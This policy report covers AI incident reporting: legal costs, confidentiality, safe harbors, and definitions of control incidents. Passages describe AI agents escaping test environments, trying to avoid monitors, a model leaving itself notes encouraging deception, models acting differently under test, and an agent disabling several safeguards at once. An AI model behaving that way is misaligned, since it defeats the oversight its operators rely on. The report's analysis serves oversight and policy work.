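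In 2007 TEPCO admitted to a more serious incident at Fukushima Daiichi. During a test in 1978, control rods had slipped out of a reactor that was shut down, starting a nuclear chain reaction that lasted more than seven hours. In 1999 rods slipped out of a reactor at another Japanese company's Shika plant and also started a chain reaction. That company hid the event until 2007 as well. Because TEPCO had hidden the 1978 incident, workers at Shika had no chance to learn from it. Sharing is supposed to prevent such repeats, though the workers might have made the same mistake even if they had known about Fukushima.

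Sharing helps most when a particular person has to act on the lesson and someone else checks that they did. A duty to report might have exposed the slipping control rods, but preventing the problems at Davis-Besse and the Fukushima tsunami disaster required more than reporting, because FirstEnergy could postpone an inspection and TEPCO could keep studying a danger it had already calculated. The evidence is more encouraging where a company can't delay so easily, such as when a software vendor faces publication of a flaw or INPO sends engineers to check whether a plant has made the changes.

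## What does reporting cost the organisation that reports, and what lowers the cost?

The paperwork for reporting an incident usually costs a company less than the lawsuits, fines and loss of investor confidence that can follow. Legal protections can lower these costs, but each one stops only certain people from using a report. None of those available in 2026 would have prevented California from suing OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face.

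### Staff time

The NRC estimates that a nuclear plant spends 80 hours on each Licensee Event Report, the detailed account it must send within 60 days. If those hours cost $150 each, the report costs $12,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns that much in 18 minutes.

CISA made a broader estimate in 2024 for its proposed rule under CIRCIA, the law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. The rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, with companies paying $1.4 billion and the government the rest. CISA expected about 210,000 reports, or roughly $6,700 in company costs per report. The largest company cost was reading the rule and working out what it required, followed by preserving data and records. Writing the reports cost less than either. A government may therefore save companies more money by writing a clear definition than by shortening the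 form.

Measures that save a company time on reporting can also increase its legal risk. CISA designed a separate form for reports that fall outside CIRCIA, with an online portal that chooses each question based on earlier answers. After a commenter complained about the amount of detail, CISA removed a question about whether the incident had broken any law or policy. At another commenter's suggestion, it proposed asking how well prepared the organisation had been, with "unprepared" as one of the answers and weak passwords and outdated software as examples. That question takes seconds to answer, but a customer's lawyer could try to use an answer of "unprepared" against the company. CISA also plans to forward some reports to other regulators under agreements with them. This could save a company from filing twice, but more officials who may be able to punish the company would see its account.

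### Lawsuits and penalties

Suppose the manager of the apartment building warns other owners that the model of door switch in its elevator wears out after five years. A month later, a passenger breaks an ankle in that elevator, which has a six-year-old switch. The passenger's lawyer can use the warning to show that the manager knew of the danger and did nothing.

AI developers face the same difficulty. A candid report may describe which safeguards fell short and "what engineers knew at the time", as Hoefer puts it, which is useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as to another developer's safety team. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reporting could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants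 a national database of AI incidents, argued that a well-designed system would lower the risk. A company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have written evidence that it had acted reasonably.

Jeanmarie's argument works well for a company that fixes what it finds, but if a company records a danger and leaves it alone, the same documents are evidence of negligence. To avoid discouraging repairs, American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof that the owner had been careless. Many courts do admit the investigation that led to the repair, however. The manager can therefore replace the switch without much legal risk, but the memo explaining why could be used as evidence against the company.

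A company that hides an incident also faces legal risks if it is discovered. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers from the ride-hailing company Uber, which paid them $100,000 and kept the theft secret for a year. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

### Investors and reputation

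Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), studied about 150 announcements of software flaws and found that the vendor's shares fell by around 0.6% on average, a loss of $860 million per announcement. The dollar figure is high partly because the sample included Microsoft. Vendors lost more when the flaw was severe or when they had no fix ready, which gives them another reason to prefer coordinated disclosure to disclosure without warning.

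Some of that loss comes from the flaw rather than the announcement, because a vendor with a dangerous flaw will have to spend money on it whether or not investors know.

In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared companies that disclosed a cyberattack with companies that withheld one until outsiders discovered it. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed a hidden attack. Amir and colleagues think that managers were hiding the worse attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even if disclosed, so the difference does not by itself show that disclosure reduces the loss.

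Even if the two figures described the same attack, some managers would still gamble on hiding it. Disclosing costs a certain 0.7%, while hiding costs 3.6% only if the attack is discovered, so hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below about 19%. Disclosing a severe attack costs more than 0.7%, which would raise that threshold. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

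These studies concern public announcements. A confidential report to an agency should cost a company little with investors unless it leaks or the incident is serious enough for securities law to require a public filing. Frontier developers will become more exposed to this kind of loss as they sell shares to the public, which Anthropic applied to do in October 2026.

One company's incidents can also damage the reputation of the whole industry. Sean McGregor told Bloomberg Government that, without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible AI company for harm done by the least responsible one. McGregor contrasted this with aviation, where the government counts accidents and customers can see how safe flying is per mile. Good statistics would let a careful AI developer show that its record was better than its rivals', but they would have to measure use as well as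 incidents, because a developer with ten times as many users will probably have more incidents even if its models are safer.

### Competitors and attackers

AI companies often want to keep secret the details that would make their reports useful to other developers, whereas nuclear utilities had few such secrets to protect. Suppose a developer spends six months discovering that a popular training method makes its models more deceptive. If it explains this to competitors, they can avoid the method without doing the research.

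Companies also worry that sharing might look like collusion. Gold Eagle, an American initiative, relies on companies to volunteer newly discovered vulnerabilities, information about how models behave and other technical secrets. In a policy brief, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) warns that companies will hesitate if doing so creates liability, antitrust concerns or risks to their reputation. The antitrust concern is easy to exaggerate when a company is warning others about a faulty safeguard, but it becomes more realistic if competitors then agree not to release a certain kind of model.

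Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing is more valuable in industries where companies' products are close substitutes, which describes frontier AI quite well. But they assume that better security attracts customers. If customers mostly choose an AI system by its price and abilities, competitors have less to gain from sharing.

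A collection of incident reports is also a target for attackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although CISA found no evidence that they had taken any. A similar database of ways to get past AI safeguards would attract both criminals and foreign intelligence services. By contrast, Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide a breach, only the hackers know about it. His point is strongest for attacks that have already happened, because a flaw that no attacker has found is safer when fewer people know about it.

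### Why lower costs may not be enough

Suppose companies A and B each know of one incident. A company loses 3 units by sharing its incident and gains 5 by receiving the other's account. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Two companies would both be better off sharing, but each gains by staying silent whatever the other does, as in the earlier example of five developers. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed a more detailed version of this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They concluded that without some added incentive, each company would back out of its promise to share and try to benefit from the others' spending on security.

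Several changes could improve the result, but they don't all work:

| Change | A's result if B shares | A's result if B is silent | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Share 2, silent 5 | Share −3, silent 0 | Silence |
| The cost of sharing falls from 3 to 1 | Share 4, silent 5 | Share −1, silent 0 | Silence |
| The cost falls to 1, and whoever shares gets help worth 2 | Share 6, silent 5 | Share 1, silent 0 | Sharing |
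| Only companies that share receive warnings | Share 2, silent 0 | Share −3, silent 0 | Sharing, if B shares |
| Silence brings an average penalty of 4 | Share 2, silent 1 | Share −3, silent −4 | Sharing |

Cutting the cost of sharing is not enough by itself, because a selfish company will avoid even a small cost if it gets nothing in return. The company needs some benefit of its own, such as expert help with the incident, or some penalty for silence. In general, a company does better to share when

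*c* − *r* < *pF*

where *c* is the cost of sharing, *r* is what the company itself gains from sharing, *p* is the chance that someone discovers its silence, and *F* is the penalty if they do. If *c* is 3, *r* is 0 and *p* is 20%, the penalty must be more than 15. If legal protection lowers *c* to 1, a penalty of just over 5 is enough. People often present protection and punishment as alternatives, but protection makes it possible to achieve the same result with a smaller punishment.

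The formula also shows a weakness in California's SB 53, which has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If a public report lowered the value of a $100 billion company by 0.7%, its owners would lose $700 million. Even a company that was certain to be caught would save money by staying silent. The law also exempts reports from public records requests, which probably does more than the fine to make reporting worthwhile.

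Sharing could also affect how much companies spend on their own security, but the two economic models differ on whether spending rises or falls. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, companies that share information spend less because they can rely partly on what others have learned. Security can still improve overall, depending on how much useful information they exchange. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing and spending rise together. Neither model establishes which effect would hold for AI developers, who might use a rival's warning to avoid a month of testing or to decide what to test next.

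### Confidential submission

The simplest way to reduce the harm to an organisation that reports is to keep its report secret, but public access laws limit a government's ability to do so. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, with an exemption for confidential commercial information. For years, courts let agencies withhold such information if publishing it would make similar information harder to obtain in future or would seriously harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

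The Critical Mass Energy Project, the anti-nuclear arm of Public Citizen, tested the exemption by asking the NRC for event reports written by INPO, the nuclear operators' private safety body. INPO had given the NRC the reports on condition that it not publish them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, with then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting. The ruling let agencies withhold information that a company volunteered if the company would not normally release it to the public. Information that the law required a company to submit still had to pass the older, stricter test.

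The ruling protected the supply of voluntary reports, but it also gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary reporting to a legal duty to report, because they could keep more information secret if they submitted it voluntarily.

The Supreme Court removed much of that difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much money individual shops received from the food stamp programme. The court held that a company does not have to show that publication would seriously harm it for its information to count as confidential. Information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A federal agency could therefore require AI developers to report incidents and have a good legal basis for keeping the reports confidential.

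The exemption lets an agency refuse a request from the public, but it doesn't stop the agency from fining the company. It also doesn't stop a judge from ordering the company to give its own copy of the report to someone who is suing it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress went further for cybersecurity in 2015. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers threat indicators and measures for defending against attacks. A company that follows the Act's procedures gets several protections:

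- Nobody can sue it for sharing the information.
- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law.
- Federal and state agencies cannot release it in response to public records requests.
- Regulators cannot use it to punish the company's lawful activities.
- The company does not give up trade secrets or legal privilege by sharing.

Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act also protects companies that monitor their own networks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

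The first protection covers the act of sharing information about a failure, but not the failure itself. Under a similar law for elevators, nobody could sue the manager for sending the warning about the switch, but the passenger could still sue over the broken ankle.

The Act also seems to cover only some AI incidents. If criminals find a way to make a model write malicious software, the developer could probably share a description of the method under the Act. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might also count as a threat. A chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose for a child would not, because the Act concerns computer security. Developers who warned one another about that failure would have no special protection.

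Companies can't rely on the Act to remain in force, either. It first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, then let it lapse again in January 2026 (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). On 8 December, three days before the latest extension was due to end, the House of Representatives introduced another short-term spending bill that would extend it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

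The Trump administration and 35 industry groups want a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the committee responsible for the law, who insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats are due to take over the committee in 2027, which could end the deadlock.

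Nobody seems to have measured how much sharing stopped during the gaps. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), by a group that tracks American cyber policy, says that weaker liability protections had strained trust between companies and the government. The uncertainty is also a burden, because a company's lawyers have to decide whether to allow sharing during a lapse without knowing whether Congress will restore the protection retroactively.

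### Legal privilege

Companies can also try to keep an investigation out of court by having lawyers run it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because someone expects a lawsuit. After the elevator accident, the manager's lawyer could hire an engineer to examine the switch and report only to the lawyer.

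Courts don't always accept this arrangement. After hackers stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. The court thought the bank would have commissioned the report even without a lawsuit, because it had already been paying Mandiant for similar work and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

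This gives lawyers a reason to limit what people can learn from an attack, so a company can end up legally safer but no better protected against the next one. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and kept the findings from the company's own security staff. Sometimes lawyers asked investigators not to write a final report.

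Legal privilege is particularly ill-suited to incident sharing because sharing an analysis can waive it. A developer that gives its full analysis to an outside evaluator or a competitor may have to give it to plaintiffs as well. Congress could solve this by providing that reporting to a named body does not waive privilege, as it already has for cyber threat indicators.

### Anonymous intermediaries

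Avin and colleagues proposed anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. They also note that outside auditors can avoid several antitrust problems, because competitors deal with the auditor and not with one another.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation shows how to protect reporters. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff can call with questions before they cut off the strip and return it to the reporter. After that, NASA cannot reveal the name even if a court demands it. The drawback is that nobody can ask the reporter a year later whether the airline fixed the problem.

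Removing names from a report protects one pilot among many thousands much better than it protects one of a handful of frontier AI developers. If a report described an agent that had filed real visa applications after a practice form failed to load, every competitor would know whose it was. An intermediary could say only that an agent had left its test environment and used a government website, but that would omit much of what another developer needs. Intermediaries are more useful for failures that several companies have had, because combining the accounts can hide each source while still showing what went wrong.

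### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise that reporting in good faith will not bring specified penalties or liability. Weaker safe harbors only bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report, so they must prove their case with other evidence. Stronger ones cancel a penalty even if the evidence is overwhelming.

CIRCIA provides the weaker kind of protection. Once its rule takes effect, nobody will be able to use a company's report to CISA, or a draft written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. A plaintiff can still obtain the company's ordinary emails and logs. This is a sensible compromise, because reporting leaves the company in roughly the same legal position as if it had not reported.

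American aviation has a stronger safe harbor with strict conditions. A pilot who breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The pilot can prove the report was on time with the strip returned from the form. The FAA can still record the violation.

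Under these conditions, a pilot can't break a rule on purpose and then avoid punishment by filing a report, or use the protection repeatedly. The conditions would be harder to apply to a frontier developer. A company that runs thousands of agents will probably have more than one violation in five years, and if it had switched off safeguards to test an agent that then escaped, it may be unclear whether the escape was inadvertent.

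### OpenAI and the White House

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company had published its findings on the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By then the Federal Trade Commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the subpoenas covered documents including some about safety incidents.

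Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by saying nothing. Other developers could easily conclude that OpenAI's openness got it into trouble, but that would be a mistake, or at least an exaggeration. Its openness may still have made the lawsuit easier to bring, since any account of which safeguards failed helps a state argue that they were inadequate. Reporting may be riskier for a developer whose incident nobody else has noticed, because silence might have kept it secret.

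The federal government, meanwhile, was moving towards leniency. In October, the White House task force had threatened companies that reported late. On 12 November, its members discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the task force then urged agencies to give companies that report voluntarily and in good faith at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility.

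News outlets disagreed about who would benefit. The newsletter described help for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks. In the July breach, Hugging Face would qualify under the first reading, and OpenAI only under the second.

A presidential memo of 7 December made part of the recommendation official. It told agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. The 12-month period does not itself give companies immunity, and until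 an agency changes its policy, a company that reports to it has little more than a sign of good intentions. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

The memo would not have protected OpenAI from California, and neither would the other remedies:

| Protection | Why it would not have stopped California's lawsuit |
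|---|---|
| Confidential submission to a federal agency | The breach was already public |
| The 2015 Act | It protects the sharing of threat indicators, not the company's conduct before an attack |
| Legal privilege | It might have covered OpenAI's exchanges with its lawyers, but not the report it published |
| An anonymous intermediary | Everyone already knew that the agents were OpenAI's |
| The December memo | A president can direct federal agencies but not a state's attorney general |

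Only California or Congress could offer a safe harbor against this kind of lawsuit, and Congress would have to override state law to do it. Without that override, even a generous federal policy would leave developers with much of the legal risk that makes them cautious.

### The case against immunity

Critics of immunity can argue that AI companies already have too little liability. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta explain that if an AI agent breaks in by itself, prosecutors may find nobody who had that intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many experts and policymakers want the companies to face consequences, though existing law may not provide a clear way to impose them. A safe harbor could remove one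 of the few pressures on developers before courts have decided how strong it is.

Lawsuits also uncover facts that a company could leave out of a voluntary report, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question engineers under oath. And people harmed by an AI system need compensation whether or not its developer was honest about the cause.

Immunity could also make developers less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 and would prevent an incident that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. If the incident would cost the developer $10 million in fines and damages, the safeguard saves it $1 million on average and is worth buying. If reporting cancels $8 million of that liability, the safeguard saves only $200,000. The developer would then expect to save money by skipping the safeguard and filing a report if the incident happens.

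This argument depends on the assumption that someone would have found out about the incident anyway. If outsiders discover only one such incident in five, a developer that stays silent expects to pay $2 million per incident instead of $10 million. The safeguard then saves it only $200,000, even without a safe harbor. In that case, a safe harbor would not make the developer any less careful, and other developers would learn about failures they would otherwise never hear about.

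Immunity is therefore hardest to justify for an attack on an outside organisation, which is likely to notice it, and easiest to justify for failures that only the developer can see. For example, an unfinished OpenAI model left itself notes encouraging deception, and no plaintiff would have known to ask for those notes.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors for candid, early reports. It also wants independent investigations of serious events and plans for fixing what went wrong, with someone checking that companies carry them out. An investigation would reveal what a company had left out of its report, and a company spared a fine would still have to fix the problem. A pilot is wise because nobody knows how many more reports a safe harbor would produce.

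A government could also protect a developer from fines when it reports an incident, while leaving victims free to sue. The developer would still have a financial reason to prevent harm, but it would also fear that a frank report will help victims in court.

Nuclear law reduces that fear by making compensation depend less on blame. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability. After a serious enough release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. An operator's frank account of its mistakes would then have little effect on whether victims were paid. AI developers have no such pool, and insurers would struggle to price one while so few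 incidents are on record.

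## Which AI events should count as reportable, and what about near misses?

A government can require a report when an AI system has done harm, or when a safeguard has failed. The American state laws mostly require reports only after harm, which is why Fischer and Presta found no breakout in 2026 that clearly met the laws' definition. A rule based on failed safeguards would cover those breakouts and many near misses, but regulators would receive far more reports.

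### Harm or a failed barrier

In the elevator example, the city would hear about the broken ankle under a harm-based rule, and about the near miss a month earlier under a rule like the NRC's. Harm-based rules produce few reports, and nobody disputes that a death matters, but they work badly when the developer can't see the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a model that helps someone make a weapon and a thief who copies a model's weights. The developer may notice either event at once, but any harm happens outside its systems, perhaps months later. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization's rules already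 require something similar in public health, where a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

A barrier-based rule that counted every failure could penalise careful developers, because a company with more safeguards has more that can fail and would file more reports. The NRC largely avoids this by asking whether the plant could still perform the function that the broken equipment served. An AI rule could similarly name a few functions, such as keeping an agent inside its test environment or ensuring that people can shut it down, and require a report when one of them fails.

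Some harms involve no failed barrier. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried them on ten cases. One case was the sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image would have triggered a response. The case met the criteria only because analysts can group events that share a cause and judge the total. A government that used only barrier-based triggers could miss cases like this, so it would also need some harm-based triggers.

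### Deciding quickly whether an event qualifies

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that a definition must give a company a clear procedure for deciding whether an event counts. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead ..." serious harm, which includes near misses but doesn't provide such a procedure. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that overloads a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on duty understands water systems, the staff can't judge what the attack could plausibly lead to. A nuclear operator can decide more easily because the NRC's rules name particular safety systems and the control room can see whether one of them started.

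Ortega proposes that before releasing a model, the developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with test results to support each claim. After release, any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours from discovering it to tell the government. For example, the case might claim that the model cannot meaningfully help someone without security expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer then found the model coaching a user through such an attack on an electrical substation, the claim would be false and the developer would have to report the incident.

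Ortega acknowledges that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. One remedy Ortega suggests is for the government to review each case and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim takes much the same judgement as deciding what the event could plausibly lead to. A developer would probably need specific claims to decide quickly whether an event is reportable, and broad claims to cover dangers that nobody predicted.

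Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The NRC's long effort to clarify its own triggers suggests this would take years to settle. The proposal also covers only models the public can use, which is a larger problem because many of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

### What the federal definitions cover

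The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 covers testing. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits can be explicit or implied policies, controls or security measures that define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

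An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Suppose an AI office assistant emails customers' bank details to a stranger. If nobody told it to, this could be a control incident. If the stranger had hidden an instruction in an earlier email, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and would not consider it the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of a deliberately sabotaged model the same way.

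There are good reasons to handle attacks separately from cases where an agent misbehaves by itself. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that security teams need extra information when there is an attacker, including how easily others could repeat the attack and how many people already know the method, because this affects whether to keep it secret until there is a fix. When an agent misbehaves by itself, there may be no attack method to keep secret, and investigators will be more interested in the agent's training and instructions.

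A developer may not know at first whether there was an attacker. The office assistant's owner might take days to find the hidden instruction. For this reason, the OECD site's article recommends a clear way to move a case from the safety team to the security team. Developers should also be able to report an event before they know which kind it is. Federal agencies already do something similar with cyberattacks. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) set a one-hour deadline for notification and leave the analysis of causes until the end.

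A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. Some events are both:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator had forbidden | Yes | Not necessarily |
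| A hacker steals a model's weights | No | Yes |

Neither definition covers every way AI can cause harm. A chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose for a child has malfunctioned but has not necessarily escaped anyone's control. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that uses a broader idea of an AI incident, which includes attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

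"Significant" is the weakest word in the federal definition because the agencies advise developers to set their own criteria and severity scores. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until they settle it, two companies could have the same incident and only one might consider it significant.

### Three test cases

The definitions give different answers for three kinds of event that developers are likely to see often:

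| Event | State laws | Failed-barrier rule | Ortega's proposal | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent gets onto the internet and harms nobody | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe | Report | No report, since the model is unreleased | Control incident, if significant |
| A user gets past a released model's safeguards and learns how to make a dangerous virus | Only if people are later hurt on a large scale | Report | Report, if the developer had claimed this was impossible | Not a control incident |
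| Testers discover that a released model can plan an attack on a power grid | No report | Depends on the rule | Probably report, if it contradicts a claim | Neither a control incident nor, in most cases, a near miss |

The agent's escape is an incident even though it harms nobody. An escape blocked by a network filter is harder to classify, because it sounds like a near miss but the agent may already have broken a rule by trying. Developers also stage escapes. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but the company had made the tasks impossible to solve any other way. An exemption like the NRC's for planned tests would cover staged escapes, as long as the agent stayed inside the area prepared for it.

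A user who gets past the safeguards counts as an attacker, so the federal definition excludes the event. Hoefer points out that such a bypass and an agent's own misbehaviour are very different events that can produce similar headlines. The bypass still deserves a report, because the developer can't see what the user does next. Gomez and colleagues would escalate it immediately if the model had helped with a biological weapon. Most bypasses are much less serious, and a government does not need to know that someone tricked a chatbot into swearing. A sensible reporting trigger would cover only bypasses of safeguards against a short list of severe dangers. If one method worked 3,000 times, the developer could file a single report that says how often it was used.

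The discovery about the power grid is different because nothing has gone wrong yet. The model gave the testers the plan they asked for, and no barrier failed. In this report's terms, the model has an AI flaw. The closest nuclear equivalent is a condition that makes a plant significantly less safe and that its safety analysis does not cover, which the plant must report within eight hours. By that standard, the developer should report the discovery if the model is in use and the developer had assumed it could not produce such a plan. If the model is still in development, the finding belongs in the developer's ordinary risk assessment. Testing is supposed to produce such findings, and a developer that had to file an urgent report after each one might test less.

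### Does nuclear-style scoring transfer?

The NRC ranks a near miss by calculating how likely it was to end in core damage, given what had already failed. An analyst could try the same for AI. Suppose an agent has left its test environment, and three safeguards still stand between it and a break-in at another company. All the numbers here are invented:

| Remaining safeguard | Chance that it fails |
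|---|---|
| A filter that blocks unapproved websites | 1 in 10 |
| An AI monitor that can stop the agent | 1 in 20 |
| A time limit that ends the session before an attack can finish | 1 in 5 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of a break-in is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that in one escape out of 20, the agent finds an administrator's password and switches off all three. In the other 19, they fail independently at the same rates as before. The chance of a break-in becomes

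0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.051, or about 1 in 20.

The shared cause makes a break-in 51 times as likely, and it also changes what the developer should fix. Making the filter ten times as reliable would lower the first estimate to 1 in 10,000, but the second would still be about 1 in 20, so protecting the password would do far more good.

AI safeguards are especially likely to fail together. Contaminated fuel can disable two diesel generators at once by accident, but an agent trying to complete a task may look for a way around every safeguard in its path. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. If the monitor is a model similar to the agent, it may also share the agent's blind spots.

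The bigger obstacle is that AI lacks failure rates like those the NRC has for pumps and generators. Anthropic's 1.5% comes from experiments that gave the model a strong reason to escape, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even many tests of a safeguard leave its failure rate uncertain. If a monitor catches all of 300 staged escapes, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, and that limit applies to real escapes only if they resemble the staged ones.

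Lessons from nuclear incident reporting may not carry over to AI. A pump works the same way during an inspection as on any other day, but a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. AI designs also change quickly, since a developer may replace its model within months and give the new one different tools.

Developers could instead score what happened, without estimating what might have happened. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* is a public version of a US government tool that scores cyberattacks in several categories, such as the effect on an organisation's work, and combines the scores. An AI version could give an event up to three points on each of four questions: how far the agent got, how much it tried to hide, how hard the damage is to undo, and how few safeguards were left. An agent that stopped at the first locked account might score 1 out of 12, while one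 that broke into another company and deleted its logs might score 11.

A score like this takes minutes to produce and needs no failure rates, but it depends on someone's choice of questions and weights. US-CERT recommends that organisations adjust its tool to their own needs. If every AI developer did that, scores from different companies would not be comparable. Scores can also understate harm that is spread across categories. In the test by Gomez and colleagues, the deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

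A common score would therefore be good enough for deciding which reports officials should read first. Unlike the NRC's figures, it would not show how close an event came to disaster.

### Tens of thousands of events

In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved problematically. These included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Some attempts had failed, some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm in the outside world.

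Companies run so many tests that large numbers of events are unavoidable. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a company that does 500,000 runs will have 5,000 events to examine. Anthropic said that in August its monitors flagged 100,000 agent transcripts a week and sent about 50 of them to human reviewers, according to an RT story reposted as nuclear-news' *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would file more than five million reports a year if every flag required one, but about 2,600 if only the cases sent to human reviewers did.

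A government could ask for different amounts of information about different events. Suppose a developer has 40,000 events in a year. The numbers in this example are also invented:

| Tier | Events | What the developer sends | Time for officials to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent affects an outside system, or a safeguard against a severe danger fails | 20 | A prompt notice and a full report on each | 20 reports × 40 hours = 800 hours |
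| An agent leaves its test environment with no outside effect, or only one safeguard stops it | 400 | One short report per cause, 40 in all | 40 reports × 5 hours = 200 hours |
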